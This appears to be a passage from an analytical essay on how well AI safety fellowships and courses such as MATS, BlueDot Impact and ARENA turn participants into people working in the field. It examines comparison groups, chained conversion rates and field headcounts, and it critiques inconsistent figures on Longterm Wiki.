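For a funder, the 14 points measure what MATS adds when other fellowships exist, while the 20 points are closer to what fellowships add in general. As more programs open, the 14-point figure should fall even if MATS gets no worse, because its rejected applicants will have better alternatives.

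The comparison could also exaggerate the program's effect. If fellows and rejected applicants compete for the same ten jobs, and the program raises the number that go to fellows from five to seven, the number that go to rejected applicants falls from five to three. The study would show a large gap between the two groups even though the total number of people employed hadn't changed.

### What comparison groups have found

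In medical research, Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, studied all applications for these grants from the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2000, including the unsuccessful ones. Both a regression discontinuity design and a standard regression showed that a grant led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. So a typical applicant would have published about five papers without the grant and six with it. Counting only winners' publications would have attributed all six to the grant.

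The result may not carry over to AI safety. Rejected biomedical researchers could often keep working on a supervisor's grant, while someone who just misses MATS may have to go back to an unrelated job, which would make the effect of MATS larger. Publications are also a different outcome from staying in the field. A later study of NIH fellowships, *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, found a robust effect on keeping people in independent research careers, but also significant limitations in the regression discontinuity method. NIH staff use their own judgement as well as reviewers' scores when they choose winners, so there is no strict score cutoff. MATS would have a similar problem with its mentors.

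The comparison closest to AI safety comes from Impact Academy, which ran a six-month program on effective altruism that covered AI alongside other global risks. *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* compares the program's 21 fellows with the 30 best rejected applicants who weren't already heavily involved in effective altruism. Only 14 of the 30 responded, though staff considered that surprisingly high for a $20 gift card.

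Among the fellows, 92% reported changing their career plans in ways they thought would make their work more impactful, compared with 71% of the rejected applicants. The 92% alone would make the program look more effective than the 21-point gap between the groups does. Ten of the 14 rejected applicants hadn't done anything similar to the program, so other courses can't explain most of their changes. They may have been ambitious young people who were likely to rethink their careers that year.

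Even the 21 points are uncertain, because the 71% is based on 14 people and has a 95% interval of 45% to 88%. The fellows' group also leaves out four of the original 25 who dropped out, which probably makes the program look more effective than it was. Impact Academy's staff also scored each person's expected contribution over their career, and scored the rejected applicants 40% lower. But staff knew who had been a fellow, and they had no baseline survey of the rejected group to show whether it had started out behind. They acknowledge that their assessment of this group could have been much more rigorous and that their conclusions could easily change within six months.

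Coefficient Giving, which funds many of these programs, may know more than it has published. Kidd says it has done several detailed internal investigations of MATS. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a member of its grantmaking staff argues that its larger surveys and many conversations point to "large and predictable effects" on people who now work on AI safety. This is some evidence that programs matter, and a field-wide survey doesn't rely on one program's alumni. But if the surveys mostly asked people already in the field what had influenced them, they left out people who took the same courses and never entered it, and they couldn't show how many of those who entered would have done so anyway.

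## Can the stages be joined into one rate from first course to paid job?

Programs don't publish figures that can be joined into one rate from first course to paid job. Multiplying the 5.7% of applicants who got a MATS offer in summer 2026 by the 78% of surveyed alumni who were working on AI safety gives 4.4%. For BlueDot Impact's 2022 cohort, the net share in the field after two years was 31%, seven times as high. Neither figure is the share of people who got paid safety jobs.

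### Multiplying the stages

Rates can be multiplied together only when each one describes the people who got through the previous step. To get from a beginners' course to a job through a fellowship, we would need the share of course-takers who apply, the share of those applicants who get in, and the share of those fellows who find a job. Nobody has published how many course-takers apply. The 4.4% omits that step, so at best it describes a course-taker who definitely applies to MATS and has the same chances as everyone else of getting in and finding a job.

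The two inputs also describe different people. The 5.7% is for people who applied to MATS in 2026, while the 78% is for people who took part between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the survey report. The 4.4% is therefore not the rate for any actual group, and it changes a lot with the choice of inputs.

| Calculation | Inputs | Share in the field |
|---|---|---|
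| One MATS application in 2026 | 5.7% × 78% | 4.4% |
| The same, counting only accepted job offers | 5.7% × 35% at most | 2% at most |
| Three MATS applications | 16% × 78% | 12% |
| One MATS application in 2022 | 33% × 78% | 26% |
| BlueDot's 2022 cohort, counted directly | 105 of 342 | 31% |

Using the 2022 admission rate almost closes the gap, but mostly by coincidence. MATS's first four programs had only about 157 alumni. If all 105 people from one BlueDot cohort who moved into the field had done so through MATS, they would make up two thirds of those alumni. Most of the 105 almost certainly entered the field another way.

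Admission rates can also change within months. Kairos (2026) reports that SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. If SPAR had accepted 500 people both times, its admission rate would have fallen from 21% to 8%. But Kairos thinks many of the extra applications were weaker, so a strong applicant's chances probably fell by much less.

People can also apply to MATS more than once. If people who applied three times had an 11% to 23% chance overall of getting a place, 9% to 18% of them would end up in the field. MATS is only one of many programs. If all three of its yearly rounds were as large as the summer 2026 round, it would train about 360 fellows a year, or about one in six of the estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people finishing research programs in 2026.

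The biggest flaw in multiplying is that it treats everyone who misses a step as lost. The full calculation is

share in the field = (share who do a fellowship × share of them who enter) + (share who don't × share of them who enter anyway)

and multiplying drops the second half. Suppose that 10% of a BlueDot cohort do a fellowship and 78% of them enter the field, which contributes about 8 percentage points. To reach 31%, about 26% of the people who didn't do a fellowship would have to enter as well. That isn't far-fetched for the 2022 cohort, since a lot of its members already planned to work in AI safety when they applied.

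Kairos has some evidence that people skip stages. Many of the roughly 80 people it traced to full-time safety roles had taken part only in its programs. It also thinks that short in-person workshops are the best way to get people who already know the arguments to switch careers. Any combined rate that includes MATS as a stage would leave out someone who went from a reading group to a workshop to a job.

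Adding more stages makes the error worse. BlueDot offered a place to 76% of its 2022 applicants, and 67% of participants in a later course attended the eighth session. Suppose half of the people who stay that long apply to MATS once. The rate from applying for the course to working in the field would then be 0.76 × 0.67 × 0.5 × 0.057 × 0.78, or 1.1%. BlueDot's count implies a rate of at least 23% (105 of 450 applicants). A chain with ten stages would give a rate near zero, even though the same people would have the same jobs.

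The rates also depend on which outcomes are counted. Counting only accepted job offers at least halves the MATS figure, but BlueDot Impact hasn't published the data needed to recalculate its 31% the same way.

Neither rate is a good forecast for someone starting a course now. The 31% describes a small and unusually committed group. The 4.4% is probably too low for a determined person who spends two years applying to several programs. It could easily be too high for the average person who takes a 30-hour course, because that person may never apply for anything.

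### Course-takers with jobs, and job-holders who took a course

The share of course-takers who get safety jobs is easy to confuse with the share of people in safety jobs who took the course, but one can rise while the other falls.

| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| People who have ever taken the course | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| People working in the field | 400 | 600 |
| People in both groups | 100 | 180 |
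| Share of course-takers who work in the field | 5% | 3% |
| Share of the field that took the course | 25% | 30% |

In the third year, the course could truthfully advertise that almost a third of the field had taken it, up from a quarter, even though its conversion rate had fallen from 5% to 3%. A hiring manager who notices that many of her colleagues took the course might conclude that it usually leads to a job, because she doesn't meet the 97% of participants who didn't get one.

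One figure converts into the other if the sizes of both groups are known:

conversion rate = share of the field that took the course × (people in the field ÷ people who took the course)

In the first year, that is 25% × 400 ÷ 2,000, or 5%. So a survey of people already in the field could give a conversion rate without anyone tracing thousands of former students.

No such survey seems to be public. 80,000 Hours came close when it asked 38 leaders of organisations how people can build the skills for a job. They mentioned BlueDot's courses most often, followed by Talos, MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. But these were recommendations, and the leaders didn't say how many of their own staff had taken each program. They may have named BlueDot most often because it's open to almost anyone.

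There are a few reversed figures for people still in training. According to *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, 29% of the participants in a summer program on machine learning safety, most of them undergraduates, had already completed AGI Safety Fundamentals (an early name for BlueDot's course) or a similar reading group. In the same list, 66% had read a book on AI safety. Many more people have presumably read such a book than taken a course, so these figures don't show that books are more than twice as effective as courses.

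The 29% doesn't show how many reading-group members went on to the summer program, and it doesn't cover jobs. Clay's finding that 12.4% of fellows had done an earlier fellowship has the same limits. MATS used a faulty form in summer 2026, so its responses can't provide a newer figure.

In the comments on *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Ryan Kidd of MATS suggested building a database of everyone working in AI safety and charting how each of them got there. This would be a good way to find out what share of people in the field came through each program, but it would give a conversion rate only if each program also published how many people it had trained.

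### Does the field have room for the claimed numbers?

If 25% of BlueDot's 10,000 alumni had safety jobs, that would be 2,500 people. Longterm Wiki's *Field Building Analysis* puts the whole field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025 (two half-time jobs make one full-time equivalent), up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 were in technical work and 500 in governance and other non-technical work. At the 21% to 30% annual growth it gives, the field would have reached 1,330 to 1,430 full-time equivalents by autumn 2026.

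The newest estimate is higher but informal. In October 2026, Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact said that something like two to three thousand people work full-time on "trying to make AI go well". The 2,500 alumni would equal 83% to 125% of that number.

The conversion formula gives a more general check. The table uses BlueDot's 10,000 alumni and both ends of Erwan's range.

| Share of the field that has taken a BlueDot course | Conversion rate if the field has 2,000 people | Conversion rate if it has 3,000 |
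|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 3% |
| 25% | 5% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 15% |
| 100% | 20% | 30% |

Even if alumni of one organisation founded in 2022 made up half the field, which would be a remarkable share, the conversion rate would be 10% to 15%. These rates include alumni who already worked in the field when they took the course, so the rate for newcomers would be lower.

MATS's 75% conversion rate implies that roughly 335 of its alumni work in the field, which would be 11% to 17% of Erwan's estimate of two to three thousand people. BlueDot could have a larger share of the field with a much lower conversion rate.

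BlueDot's older claims are equally hard to reconcile with the headcount. In a 2025 job advertisement, BlueDot Impact said that it had trained about 5,000 people and that around 1,000 of them (20%) worked in "high-impact jobs". Those 1,000 would be about nine in ten of the 1,100 people in the 2025 headcount, and more than the roughly 700 people the field had added since 2022. The advertisement also announced a plan to place another 1,000 people in 2025.

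The yearly numbers support the same conclusion. BlueDot Impact lists 400 people trained in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, a total of 4,800, which is close to the 5,000. If 25% of the 2024 students had found safety jobs within six months, that would be 875 people. Longterm Wiki estimates that the whole field grew from about 900 people in 2024 to 1,100 in 2025. Employers also replace people who leave, so more than 200 people must have started jobs, but 875 from one organisation's courses is very hard to believe.

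Still, the headcount is probably too low. BlueDot counted 123 people from its 2022 course in the field at the start of 2024, when Longterm Wiki's estimates put the field at between 400 and 900 people. If both figures covered the same kinds of people, one run of one course would have supplied 14% to 31% of everyone in AI safety. More likely, BlueDot counted doctoral students and independent researchers whom the headcount mostly missed. Longterm Wiki warns that many people work on safety at organisations that don't call themselves safety organisations, particularly universities.

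The 25% could still be true if many of the "impactful roles" that BlueDot Impact counts are in biosecurity, or in government offices and company security teams that the headcount misses. Some people will also have left their roles since.

Suppose the 10,000 are 7,500 different people, because some took several courses, and 6,000 of them finished at least six months ago. If 25% of those 6,000 landed an impactful role, that is 1,500 people. If a third of the roles were outside AI safety, for example in biosecurity, 1,000 people would be left, or 33% to 50% of Erwan's two to three thousand. That share is high but possible. BlueDot's 25% would still be accurate, but the rate for AI safety roles would be 17% of the 6,000.

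These proportions are invented, and BlueDot's totals are a bit uncertain. Its yearly figures add up to 1,300 people by the end of 2023, but it claimed more than 2,000 graduates in its review of that year. Perhaps only one count includes people who signed up, or perhaps one counts courses and the other counts people.

### Where the rates on wikis come from

Longterm Wiki presents 37% as a general "training program conversion" rate, but the figure comes from one cohort of one online course, BlueDot's in 2022, and includes the 18 people who already worked in the field. The page's summary pairs this rate with a cost of $5,000 to $40,000 per career change, a range that comes from ARENA and MATS, which are more expensive in-person programs.

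Longterm Wiki's cost estimates are inconsistent. It puts MATS at $20,000 to $40,000 per participant but $10,000 to $40,000 per career change, and ARENA at $5,000 to $15,000 per participant but $1,000 to $15,000 per career change. The cost per career change can't be lower than the cost per participant, because some participants don't change careers. ARENA's fifth round had 28 participants and eight confirmed positions, so at the estimated cost per participant, each position cost $17,500 to $52,500. Most of those eight people had arranged their positions before they arrived, so the cost per position that ARENA caused would be higher.

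The low end of BlueDot's range of $140 to $2,000 per career change is the figure Longterm Wiki elsewhere gives as the cost per student. The same page also gives the cost per student as $440, which appears to be BlueDot's £440 with the wrong currency sign.

Longterm Wiki's table also doesn't support its claim that more selective programs have higher placement rates. The "placement rate" it lists for MATS is actually the share of fellows who published their results, 75%. ARENA's entry is the eight positions, or 29% of that round. Elsewhere the page gives this as "8+ direct placements per cohort", though none of the other four ARENA rounds with published figures had that many. The highest actual placement rate in the table is 37%, for BlueDot, the least selective of the three programs.

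No published data support BlueDot's 25% figure or the 20% implied by its job advertisement. The 25% on Longterm Wiki doesn't confirm BlueDot's figure, because the wiki copied it from BlueDot's home page.
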